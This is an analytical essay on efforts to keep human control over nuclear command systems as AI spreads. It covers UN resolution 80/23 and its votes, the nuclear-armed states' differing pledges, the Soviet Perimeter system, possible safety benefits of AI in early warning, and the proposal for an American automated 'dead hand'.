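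They differ more on how the rule should relate to disarmament. Most NPT parties said in the opening debate that nuclear weapons make the world less secure, according to *NPT News in Review* (2026), a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation. Sethi and Samudra report that the New Agenda Coalition, a group of six states including Egypt and Mexico, told the conference that disarmament "should not be conditioned by a security context". Many of these states suspect that safety rules will become an excuse for keeping the weapons, so they usually present a rule on human control as a stopgap.

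### The General Assembly resolution of 2025

Mexico had already taken the idea to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft in July 2025 and introduced the text on 30 October. According to UN Transcripts' automatic transcript, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate said the draft would cost nothing and set up no new mechanism, and warned that ignoring the problem could lead to catastrophe. The committee voted on the draft the next day.

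The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly:

- "demands" human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, with or without AI, until the weapons are gone;
- urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other states voluntarily how they carry this out;
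- stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, including at meetings of parties to relevant treaties;
- puts the subject on its agenda for autumn 2026.

The first paragraph covers more than the decision to launch. China and the United States had affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons", a phrase the Assembly quotes in the preamble. Control over the whole command system would also cover the software that interprets radar signals or drafts options for a president. But the Assembly defined neither control nor oversight. An officer who can switch a program off arguably oversees it, even if nobody checks what it produces. Ray Acheson, who directs Reaching Critical Will, supported the resolution but pointed out that its language does not necessarily keep AI out of NC3 (Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor,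 Vol. 23, No. 4*).

The second paragraph also has a gap if "nuclear-weapon states" means the same there as in the NPT, because the Assembly then did not ask India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea to publish anything. A General Assembly resolution on disarmament is a recommendation that governments may ignore, despite the strong word "demands".

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists these results in the order yes, no, abstain. The last two rows show other resolutions from the same session for comparison.

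| Text | First Committee | General Assembly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI in NC3, whole resolution | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |
| Its preamble paragraph on AI's technical failings | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Its paragraph on the 2026 agenda | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Military AI in general | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 |
| Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

No nuclear-armed state voted yes in the Assembly. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea cast six of the nine votes against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. The Non-Aligned Movement supported human control at the NPT conference, but none of its three nuclear-armed members, India, Pakistan and North Korea, voted yes in the Assembly.

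The resolution on military AI in general won 49 more votes in the Assembly than Mexico's. Most governments were therefore willing to discuss military AI at the UN, but the nuclear subject or Mexico's text put some of them off. Japan, which the United States protects with nuclear weapons, said it abstained over the balance between AI's risks and opportunities. The sponsors may also have put some governments off. The UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists the original sponsors as Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, which all belong to the TPNW.

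The tally does not show how many governments reject human control itself, because nobody called a separate vote on the paragraph that demands it. One of the two separate votes was on a preamble paragraph warning that AI systems can malfunction, hallucinate or be compromised by an intruder, with catastrophic results. The other was on whether to discuss the subject again a year later. Eight states voted against doing so, although it is hard to oppose on technical grounds.

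Some states that voted yes still had complaints, according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025)). Switzerland abstained on the paragraph about AI's failings because it seemed to mix ordinary computer weaknesses with problems specific to AI, and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident. The Swiss delegate also wanted the text to say more about what human control requires in the nuclear field and how AI might reduce the risk of war. Egypt thought Mexico had given up too much. Its delegate regretted that the text had lost much of its ambition on disarmament and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Mexico's concessions did not win over any nuclear-armed state, though the Swiss statement suggests that they helped win support from governments in the middle.

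### The argument, step by step

No delegation set out the whole case in one speech. Put together from what governments and experts have said, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A mistaken nuclear launch is irreversible.
2. A machine cannot bear responsibility for the decision, and cannot judge the context well enough to make it.
3. Rivals may automate in order to be faster, unless all of them are bound not to.
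4. A government can withdraw a national pledge whenever it likes.
5. Nuclear-armed states therefore need to make a shared commitment.

**Irreversibility** is an empirical claim and the hardest to dispute, since nobody can recall a launched ballistic missile. But it applies equally to human mistakes. It is a reason to minimise errors, and would favour human control only if humans make fewer errors than machines or are better at catching them. Supporters of nuclear deterrence would add that failing to respond to a real attack is also an irreversible error.

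The moral argument for a rule is about responsibility. Cameroon told the First Committee that "No algorithm should ever decide the fate of humanity", as Acheson reports. The principle is less controversial than the votes on Mexico's resolution might suggest. According to SIPRI, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons, which works by consensus, has already agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea are parties to the convention under which the group meets.

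The weak point in the argument from responsibility is that, after a nuclear war, there might be no court left to try a president who had ordered a launch by mistake, and no voters to remove one. Accountability might still matter beforehand, because people who expect to be blamed, or who know what they would be doing, may hesitate. Other supporters think it is wrong for a machine to decide whether millions of people die, even if the machine would decide well. This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths, and better data on AI's reliability will not settle the disagreement.

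The argument about judging context depends on what machines can do, so new evidence could change it. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a speech to a meeting of Nobel laureates in Italy, Kimball (2026) called today's large language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for tasks such as intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions, and warned that they can behave in ways nobody programmed. A rule based on these failings could lose its justification as the models improve.

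A stronger version of this claim is that developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack with which to train or test a program. A program could therefore do very well in exercises and simulations without anyone knowing how it would perform in a real attack. Better models do not solve this problem. But human officers have no experience of a nuclear attack either, so supporters of the rule need to show that people handle such an unfamiliar situation better than software does.

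Rivalry is the reason for a rule that covers everyone. Mozambique told the First Committee that decision-support software already permeates early-warning and command systems and shortens the time for decisions. That is a stronger claim than Kristensen and Korda's assessment that AI has mostly routine uses in these systems. Kimball has better evidence, citing the commander of US nuclear forces, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were now "integral" to the command's mission of analysing large streams of data. Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who helps set the Doomsday Clock, worries that putting AI into nuclear weapons is in some sense inevitable without very strong pressure against it (TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*).

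This is probably the weakest of the five steps. Evidence that militaries use AI to analyse data does not show that they are racing to automate launch. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep the decision, including not wanting to give anybody or anything else such power. If a rival did automate its launches, copying it would help only a state that feared losing its missiles on the ground before it could fire them. A state with submarines that can survive a first strike has little to gain. The argument from rivalry is stronger for decision support, where a government may well believe that faster analysis gives a rival an advantage. A rule that covered only the final decision would not affect that competition.

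National pledges can change, and Kimball argues that "Changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate". He has a good example in the declaration on military AI that the US State Department drafted in 2023 for other governments to join. The draft included a sentence on maintaining human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the current version does not. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare 2025) reports that the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one in 2025.

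However, the American pledge survived the change of government. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" when informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. The pledge has so far proved more durable than some joint commitments, even though a government could drop it. Sethi and Samudra write that the nuclear-weapon states refused in 2026 to reaffirm commitments such as their "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. Russia suspended its participation in New START even though that treaty was binding.

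A shared commitment is therefore better than a national one only if it is harder to leave, which depends on its form. A General Assembly resolution that the nuclear-armed states voted against does not commit them to anything. A text they agreed to at an NPT conference would be political rather than legal, but other parties could hold them to it every five years. Kimball would accept either coordinated action or a binding agreement. Mexico asked for much less in its resolution, mainly published policies and more discussion. The case for an international rule also rests on a moral premise, often unstated, that governments without nuclear weapons are entitled to a say in how others control them. Most non-nuclear-weapon states think they plainly have this right, because they would suffer from an error and because they gave up the weapons themselves.

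### Would the rule be empty?

Critics can accept all five steps and still argue that a rule would change nothing if every government already keeps humans in control of nuclear weapons. No government says it intends to automate launch. Russia called the NPT language unnecessary. Britain has promised human political control of its nuclear weapons "at all times", and China has said that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

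Supporters reply that this makes the rule easy to adopt. A government that intends to keep its promise gives up nothing by making it jointly with others, and Mexico's text would not have required a new body or budget. The rule would matter if a future leader or a frightened general staff no longer wanted to keep that promise. The Soviet designers of Perimeter considered a fully automatic version, so somebody could plausibly do so again. Officials who opposed such a system could then point to an international commitment, and abandoning it would alarm allies as well as enemies.

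Nuclear testing offers some support for this. Almost every country refrains from testing although the test-ban treaty is not in force, and China denied the American accusation of a secret test rather than claiming a right to test. Even an incomplete rule seems to have discouraged testing. But the comparison overstates how well a rule on human control would work, because seismic sensors can detect most nuclear explosions but not a change in launch software. A government could break the rule secretly and face no consequences unless somebody found out.

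The voting record is also evidence that the rule is controversial. Sethi and Samudra take the refusal of even a softer formula at the NPT conference as a sign that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the issue as a bargaining chip. They may be right, but the refusal has other possible explanations, including dislike of outside scrutiny and a suspicion that a narrow rule would lead to broader ones.

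The suspicion that such a rule would be empty has some basis. Kimball considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He would also keep AI that assists early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, stop militaries from using AI to select nuclear targets, and have nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts. These measures would have substance because they would restrict things that militaries may actually want to do, but that would also make them a burden. A rule limited to the launch decision should burden the nuclear-armed states very little, but it would leave them free to build almost everything that worries Kimball.

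## What the nuclear-armed states have promised and what they refuse

The 75 members of the TPNW appealed for human control in December 2026, the American radio station WGAU reported. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had already endorsed the principle, while Israel and North Korea have made no such statement. Yet none of the nine voted for the General Assembly's resolution in 2025, partly because most of them have promised less than the Assembly demanded.

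### The United States, Britain and France

The three Western nuclear powers have made the most detailed pledge. In a 2022 joint working paper, which Kimball quotes, they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. On paper, this covers the whole process from satellite detection to launch. "Informing" includes the steps before a decision, such as judging whether an attack is real and drafting options, and "executing" includes sending the order and firing.

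The wording is still open to interpretation, because each government decides for itself which actions are "critical", and "involvement" could mean an officer who watches a screen while software does the work. Britain's separate formula, human political control "at all times", concerns who is in charge of the weapons rather than how much its officers rely on software.

The United States put a similar sentence in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of its nuclear policy. According to Saalman (2026), in the SIPRI survey *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, the United States promised a human "in the loop" for critical actions, and the promise covered decisions to stop using nuclear weapons as well as to start. The other governments' pledges do not mention ending a nuclear war, which would also depend on messages getting through and being believed.

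Congress added a statement of policy in 2024 that AI must not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This principle covers the last step, when people must act before a weapon fires, but not the quality of the information the president receives. A 2023 bill would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not become law.

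Donald Trump's return to office made the American position less certain for a while. Saalman pointed out in February 2026 that the administration had not published a nuclear posture review, and that its AI plan put competitiveness ahead of regulation. That spring the administration promised the NPT conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases", which settled part of the question. The promise covers both "informing and executing" the president's decisions and drops the 2022 pledge's qualifier "critical", so read literally it is broader. But many people and programs contribute to what a president hears in a crisis, and one officer reading out a briefing assembled by software would arguably satisfy the promise.

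American policy is also looser for conventional weapons, where the government asks for "human judgement" over the use of force rather than "human control". Saalman notes that this could cause difficulties with platforms that carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. The same bomber could fall under either standard depending on which weapons it is carrying.

### China

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The two governments' separate accounts of the meeting both say the leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The leaders also agreed that military AI called for prudence. The affirmation of human control is narrower than the Western pledge, because it covers the decision but not the warning before it or the launch after it. Kimball says the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how each puts the principle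 into practice.

China's own papers are vaguer than the Lima statement, which named nuclear weapons. In 2021 China told the United Nations that humans should control "relevant weapon systems", and after the Lima statement it returned to that phrase in a November 2025 white paper on arms control. Saalman takes this as a sign that the Chinese position is ambiguous and could change. China has not withdrawn the Lima statement, and a nuclear missile is plainly a weapon system, so its officials may simply prefer the older phrase. But the phrase might not cover early-warning radars and programs that advise commanders, because they are not obviously weapon systems.

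This matters more for China than it would have ten years ago, because the Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning. China's command arrangements are also largely secret. Saalman cites a report for a US Air Force research institute that found launch orders would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the missile units, bypassing the regional commands. That would be quick, but it would also leave fewer people who could question an order.

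### Russia

When the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 in December 2025, it took note of statements on human control by China, the United States, France and Britain, but did not mention one by Russia. Five months later Russia included one in its report to the NPT conference. According to Kimball, Russia said that people's involvement and judgement have "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", under strict oversight by the country's highest military and political leaders. It called this approach "an immutable constant".

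"The field of nuclear weapons" is very broad and could include everything from warning to maintenance. But "a decisive role" is weaker than control, because people can play a decisive role in a process that is partly automatic. The sentence also describes what Russia says it does now, whereas the Western governments made a promise about the future.

### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

India told the First Committee in November 2025 that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the automatic transcript from UN Transcripts. Its published 2003 nuclear doctrine already reserves the decision to retaliate for the civilian political leadership. India has said very little else on the subject. Saalman found Indian officials reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI, and noticed that references to nuclear disarmament in documents from India's international AI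 summits were disappearing from the internet.

Pakistan has said the most of the four. In a paper for the United Nations on military AI, it supported "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and urged the nuclear-weapon states to endorse the principle. It wants states to negotiate a commitment to such control, a ban on using AI to attack other countries' nuclear command systems, and limits on AI that could make a pre-emptive strike easier. Pakistan has its own interest in the last two, because it worries that better surveillance could persuade an enemy that it can find and destroy Pakistan's nuclear forces first. No other nuclear-armed state has proposed such a full list, but Pakistan still abstained on the 2025 resolution.

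Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, so it cannot easily announce how it controls them. North Korea has no known policy on AI in nuclear command. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces gives Kim Jong Un all the decisive powers, but it also provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" under a prearranged plan. This probably refers to standing orders for officers rather than to a computer. Even so, the law is the only official text from a nuclear-armed state that openly describes launching without a new decision by the leader.

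### How much the pledges cover

The table compares the most recent or most specific words from each government. "Unclear" means that the wording could reasonably support either answer.

| State | Decision to use | Warning and advice | Carrying out the order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Britain and France (2022, repeated 2025) | Yes | "Critical" actions | "Critical" actions |
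| China (2024, 2025) | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Russia (2026) | Yes, as a "decisive role" | Unclear | Unclear |
| India (2025) | Yes | No | No |
| Pakistan (2025) | Yes, as a principle for all | No | No |
| Israel | No statement | No statement | No statement |
| North Korea | No statement on AI | No statement on AI | No statement on AI |

All seven have only the decision to use nuclear weapons in common. None of them mentions war planning, the peacetime work of choosing targets and preparing the options that a president would see in a crisis. The Western word "informing" might cover this work, but it might not apply to a plan that software helped write years earlier, because nobody was informing a decision at the time.

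The pledges also barely cover what a weapon does after launch. Russia is testing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. A person could satisfy every pledge in the table by ordering it to sea, yet have limited means of supervising or recalling it after that.

Governments have put few of these promises into agreements that other countries can join. SIPRI (2025) found only a few state initiatives that directly address AI in nuclear forces, including the 2022 working paper and an action plan from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. Saalman reports that 63 countries endorsed the plan in 2024, but China and India did not. The United States promoted the summits' declarations at first, but by July 2026 Kimball was listing it with Russia and China among the countries whose support was missing.

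### The reasons for refusing

Russia objected to the language on human control at the NPT conference on the grounds that the rule is unnecessary, which follows from the claim that Russian practice is an "immutable constant". The Western three imply something similar. On the day the First Committee voted on Mexico's resolution, they explained why they could not support it and then repeated their own pledge in full.

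Supporters of the rule point out that a government loses nothing by repeating a promise it already keeps, so already keeping it is a better reason for indifference than for voting no. In 2024, China and the United States evidently thought the promise was worth making jointly, though neither was obliged to.

**The text was one-sided.** In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, Britain and the United States gave a single objection to Mexico's draft: it did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The draft did include a paragraph on benefits, but it was mostly about using AI to verify disarmament and offered little to a government that hopes AI will improve its early warning. Australia made nearly the same complaint but still voted yes.

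A larger difference is that the three states have promised human control over critical actions, while the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire command systems. Software that reroutes a message around a broken link without human approval might be compatible with their pledge and still fall short of the Assembly's demand. The three states may have had this difference in mind, but they did not give it as a reason.

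**The terms have no agreed meaning.** Russia's delegate told the First Committee that states share no understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", and that any commitment would therefore be "speculative in nature" and open to different readings (UN Transcripts has an unofficial English version). Russia considered the draft premature because it prejudged wider talks on military AI that had made little progress. India also said the concepts needed more discussion.

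They are right that the key terms lack agreed definitions. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* finds that states broadly agree on human control over nuclear decisions but not on what it means or how to carry it out. But Russia did not define "involvement", "judgment" or "decisive role" in its own report either. Vague terms are a problem in a treaty, where one party may accuse another of a violation, but less of one in a political statement. Mexico's resolution also asked for talks to develop the common understandings that Russia says are missing.

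**This is the wrong forum.** Here the nuclear-armed states disagree with one another as well as with Mexico:

- Russia wants to discuss the subject mainly among states that have nuclear weapons, and only as part of broader talks on strategic stability.
- The United States does not want the United Nations involved. In its *Explanation of vote* on the separate resolution on military AI, it said it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI", which it called a threat to sovereignty and innovation. It was willing to talk to other countries outside the UN.
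- Pakistan wants the opposite. It says that governance of military AI belongs within the UN, and it would negotiate the nuclear part in the Conference on Disarmament, a 65-member body in Geneva that works by consensus.

Pakistan likes the Geneva conference because every militarily important state has an equal voice there and can protect its interests. But any member can block the conference's work, and Pakistan itself has spent years blocking talks there on fissile material. The conference has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban in 1996. An NPT text would not suit Pakistan either, which told the First Committee that it is not bound by anything a Review Conference decides.

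The preference for a small group of nuclear powers is defensible, because only those states can change their command systems and they may speak more freely without an audience. But Russia would be more credible if the five nuclear-weapon states were holding such talks. American and Russian resistance also extends beyond nuclear weapons and the General Assembly. In November 2026 the two countries helped weaken an agreement on autonomous weapons and left open whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

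**The details must stay secret.** Russia called these "extremely sensitive issues", and it has a good case for secrecy here. An enemy who knew which signals a warning program relies on, and how it weighs them, would have a better chance of fooling it. Pakistan's paper lists data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data a program learns from, as a possible cause of war.

The Assembly tried to allow for the need for secrecy by asking governments to inform others about their safeguards voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security". Secrecy is a good reason to refuse outside inspection of the software but a poor reason to withhold a policy, because a country can say that a person must confirm every warning without revealing how the software works. The United States publishes more about its command system than any other nuclear power.

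### What AI is known to do in nuclear command

The public evidence is patchy and mostly American. In October 2024 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that advanced AI and data analytics gave "decision advantage" and strengthened deterrence. He also saw a chance to integrate conventional and nuclear capabilities more effectively. Kimball reports that the Pentagon plans to connect the conventional and nuclear command systems, which could make a cyberattack on one look like an attack on the other. In March 2026 the next commander testified that AI was "integral" to analysing the command's data.

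These official statements are not very specific. Strategic Command's data could be intelligence on foreign missiles, maintenance records or something else, and neither quotation shows that AI helps to judge whether an attack is under way. Commanders also have a reason to sound enthusiastic, since the 2026 statement presented the use of AI as part of the Pentagon's drive for an "AI-first" workforce.

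Saalman surveyed three countries and collected far more detail by reading technical journals, trade press and industry reports alongside official papers. The table separates the examples closest to warning and command from the rest.

| Country | Nearest to warning and command | Other nuclear-related uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Diagnostics and assurance for parts of the NC3 system, including terminals that pass orders to bomber crews | Maintenance and planning for B-52 bombers; management of the warhead stockpile; AI-piloted aircraft that could fly alongside nuclear-capable ones |
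| China | Situational awareness and decision making in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers | Missile guidance; satellite modelling; uncrewed aircraft and vessels |
| India | Analysis of threat patterns, with no clear nuclear role | Missile production; warship management; surveillance drones |

Most of these examples concern missiles, aircraft or factories. The American entries closest to the launch sequence concern maintenance, which fits Kristensen and Korda's view that AI mainly has routine uses in nuclear command. The Chinese entries are potentially more important, because early-warning software affects what leaders believe in the first minutes of a crisis. They are also harder to confirm, since a report that a Chinese radar uses AI does not show that the radar feeds the nuclear warning system or that commanders rely on its output. Saalman is also careful about the American entries,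 describing areas where AI "may have been" integrated as well as those where it is.

Adoption may be slow. SIPRI (2024) points to technological and logistical obstacles in the nuclear field, where much of the equipment is old and has to work every time. The US Air Force used eight-inch floppy disks in one of its nuclear messaging systems until 2019. But Saalman found only examples that somebody was willing to write about, and the most sensitive uses would be the last to appear in a trade magazine.

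None of the reported uses clearly breaks any government's pledge. This is mildly reassuring about automated launch, which nobody has been shown to be building, but it also means that the pledges have not yet visibly stopped anyone from doing anything. Saalman suggests that the three countries start their talks from particular functions, such as early warning or maintenance, because comparable information about those is available on all sides, whereas official positions are opaque and keep shifting.

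### Perimeter

The best-known example of automation in nuclear command is Perimeter, the Soviet system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. It is much older than current AI, and Russia may still use it.

The hardware is well documented. Soviet engineers replaced a missile's warhead with a radio transmitter. If ordinary communication links failed, this command rocket would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving forces. In a November 1984 test, a command rocket sent an order to an intercontinental missile at the Baikonur test site, and the missile took off. The system entered service in 1985. The United States had its own command rockets from the 1960s until 1991, but it relied on people to launch them.

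What happened before the rocket took off is less certain. Most of what outsiders know comes from former Soviet officers and designers who talked after the Cold War, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on the system. By his account it worked roughly like this:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switched the system on. It did not stand ready to fire in peacetime.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, radiation, shaking of the ground and changes in air pressure.
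3. The system checked whether its links to the General Staff were still working. If they were, it assumed that somebody in authority was alive and left the decision to them.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could then launch the command rockets.

On this account, Perimeter used a few measurements to infer that the leaders were probably dead, then unlocked a power that the officers did not otherwise have. It did not decide to start a nuclear war. The nickname "Dead Hand" suggests a machine that fires with nobody involved. Yarynich and others said the military rejected that version, but some other accounts describe a more automatic system, and no public documents settle the matter.

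The present state of Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, is even less clear. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it existed and was on duty, and a retired chief of staff of the same forces said in 2018 that it had been improved, but neither explained how it now works. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, invoked it as a threat during an online quarrel with Trump in the summer of 2025, but revealed nothing about the technology. There is no good public evidence that Russia has added modern AI to it.

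If Yarynich was right, and if the bunker crew is still there, Perimeter is compatible with Russia's claim that human judgement plays a decisive role. It is harder to reconcile with the claim of strict oversight by the highest leadership, because the leaders would have exercised that oversight in advance and would be dead by the time the officers decided whether to launch. The officers would have very little information on which to base that decision. They would be underground and cut off from Moscow, and almost everything they knew about the war would come from the same sensors whose readings had just triggered their authority to launch.

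## Two objections: AI could make nuclear forces safer, and human control may not be enough

Supporters of military AI might object that Guterres's demand for human control will discourage useful technology, such as the better software that the officers in Perimeter's bunker needed. Others might say the demand offers too little protection, because people in the officers' position control hardly anything, even if no machine decides for them.

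### How AI could lower the risk

Militaries collect far more information than their analysts can read. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, reports that the US Navy was using as little as 5 percent of its sensor data in 2014. He also describes how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963. Before then, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without this evidence that nuclear warheads had arrived. Software that recognised the ship in both sets of pictures might have warned them. O'Brien's case for automation is limited, however, and he opposes automated launch.

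AI might also filter out false alarms. A program could learn to recognize sunlight on clouds or a burning gas pipeline in infrared satellite data, and compare a suspicious signal with radar data. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, expect that properly designed AI could improve early warning and so make a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

How much this would help depends on how rare real attacks are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in 100,000 and each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks. The chance that an alarm is real is roughly the daily chance of a detected attack divided by the sum of that chance and the daily chance of a false alarm.

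| Warning system | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sensor | 1 day in 1,000 | 1% |
| One sensor, with AI that removes nine in ten false alarms | 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors that must agree | 1 day in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| The same two sensors, read by one program that misreads both on 1 day in 10,000 | About 1 day in 10,000 | 9% |

In this example the AI filter prevents most of the scares, but an alarm that gets through is still probably false. A second independent sensor helps much more, but a flaw in the program that combines the two can undo the benefit. As a possible remedy, Depp and Scharre suggest using two AI systems with different algorithms, trained on different data, but this would not help if both received the same bad input. In 1979, somebody loaded a training tape into an American warning computer. Lin (2025), in *Artificial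 Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, thinks an AI would almost certainly have been fooled by it, because a realistic tape imitates all the sensors at once.

### Would leaders use the time to think?

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The next month, he said that if a president asked how to carry out a plan, he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025).

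The president could spend the two hours saved on consulting allies and calling the adversary, or could attack two hours sooner. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) says AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it extends the time for decisions. A participant at a February 2026 meeting in Washington pointed out that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy goes through people, who are slow. The meeting's report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), contrasts this with the Pentagon's description of military AI as a race. To make their case, proponents would have to show that commanders will use faster analysis to think for longer, and Cotton's example does not show that they will.

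### Safer uses and riskier ones

Major General Ty Neuman, who oversaw strategic plans at the Air Force command that runs American bombers and land-based missiles, wants AI to help with communications. In a war, some links between the president and the forces might be jammed or compromised. Neuman told a 2025 symposium, which TWZ attended, that a human operator could not work out the fastest and safest route for a message, so AI would have to do it. He also wanted a person to check that the transmitted data was right. A person could check the text of an order but, by Neuman's account, could not judge the route. The same technology could also carry an order to stop, which might matter even more.

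AI could also strengthen human control by keeping unreliable or unauthorised people away from the weapons. The United States continuously evaluates people who work with nuclear weapons for problems such as debt, drug use and mental illness. Lin suggests AI could flag worrying information for a human reviewer and help confirm people's identities at entrances by recognising how they walk.

Treaty monitoring is another promising use. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists it among AI's possible stabilising effects, and the Federation of American Scientists includes "verification support" among the lower-risk uses that it says the US government should try first. When a program spots a change in satellite images, an analyst has days to check it, and a mistake would not normally lead to war.

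Lin offers six tests for telling a safer use from a riskier one:

- mistakes have small consequences;
- businesses are developing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- the output can be compared with a known right answer;
- the rest of the system still works if the AI fails;
- there is a way to limit the damage from the worst failure.

Predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a part will break, passes nearly all of them. Interpreting a missile warning fails at least the first, third and fourth. It fails the fourth because nobody has data from a real attack. The case for AI is therefore weakest for early warning, where its benefits could be largest. A tool can also start in a safe role and gradually take on a dangerous one. The Federation of American Scientists recommends new tests and a new policy decision before any support tool moves closer to the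 decision to use nuclear weapons.

Better surveillance may also frighten the other side. Lin and Shanahan both warn that AI might help a country find its rival's missile submarines. That country might feel safer, but its rival could fear losing its ability to retaliate and be tempted to fire first.

Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how an enemy would react to an attack, while leaving the decision to people. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he imagines the United States destroying a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons. In his example, a model might give a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, 20 percent of no response, 10 percent of a nuclear strike on Guam and 2 percent of one on Hawaii.

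Peters argues that if AI predicts such reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it. Developers could test a model on past crises, but no nuclear power has ever answered an attack with a nuclear strike, so they cannot check the 10 and the 2 against real cases. A commander might still treat these numbers as measurements. Peters would make the model one input among several, and agrees with Guterres that people must make the final decision. Cotton says the same. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, a senior Air Force officer responsible for nuclear policy, also promised at the 2025 symposium that the president would always decide.

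### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, did not make that concession. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they suggested that the United States might need an automated system to respond to a nuclear attack. Their reasoning was as follows:

1. An enemy holds back only if it believes that the United States will detect an attack, choose a response and get the order out.
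2. New weapons leave less time for this. Stealthy cruise missiles are hard to see coming, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch.
3. An enemy might therefore come to think that it could destroy the American leadership or its communications before the president acted.
4. To prevent this, the president would approve responses in advance. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and order it.

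The proposal has a serious theory of deterrence behind it. An enemy might gamble that a president would hesitate to kill millions of people, particularly after a limited strike, but it could not count on a machine to hesitate. One article in War on the Rocks, the American defence journal that also published the proposal, explains that leaders who delegate the launch to a computer give up the choice to hold back, which makes the threat more believable. Another article there traces the idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who imagined a "little black box" that would respond automatically, giving the enemy less reason to test anyone's resolve. For this to work, the enemy would have to know about the box and believe that it worked.

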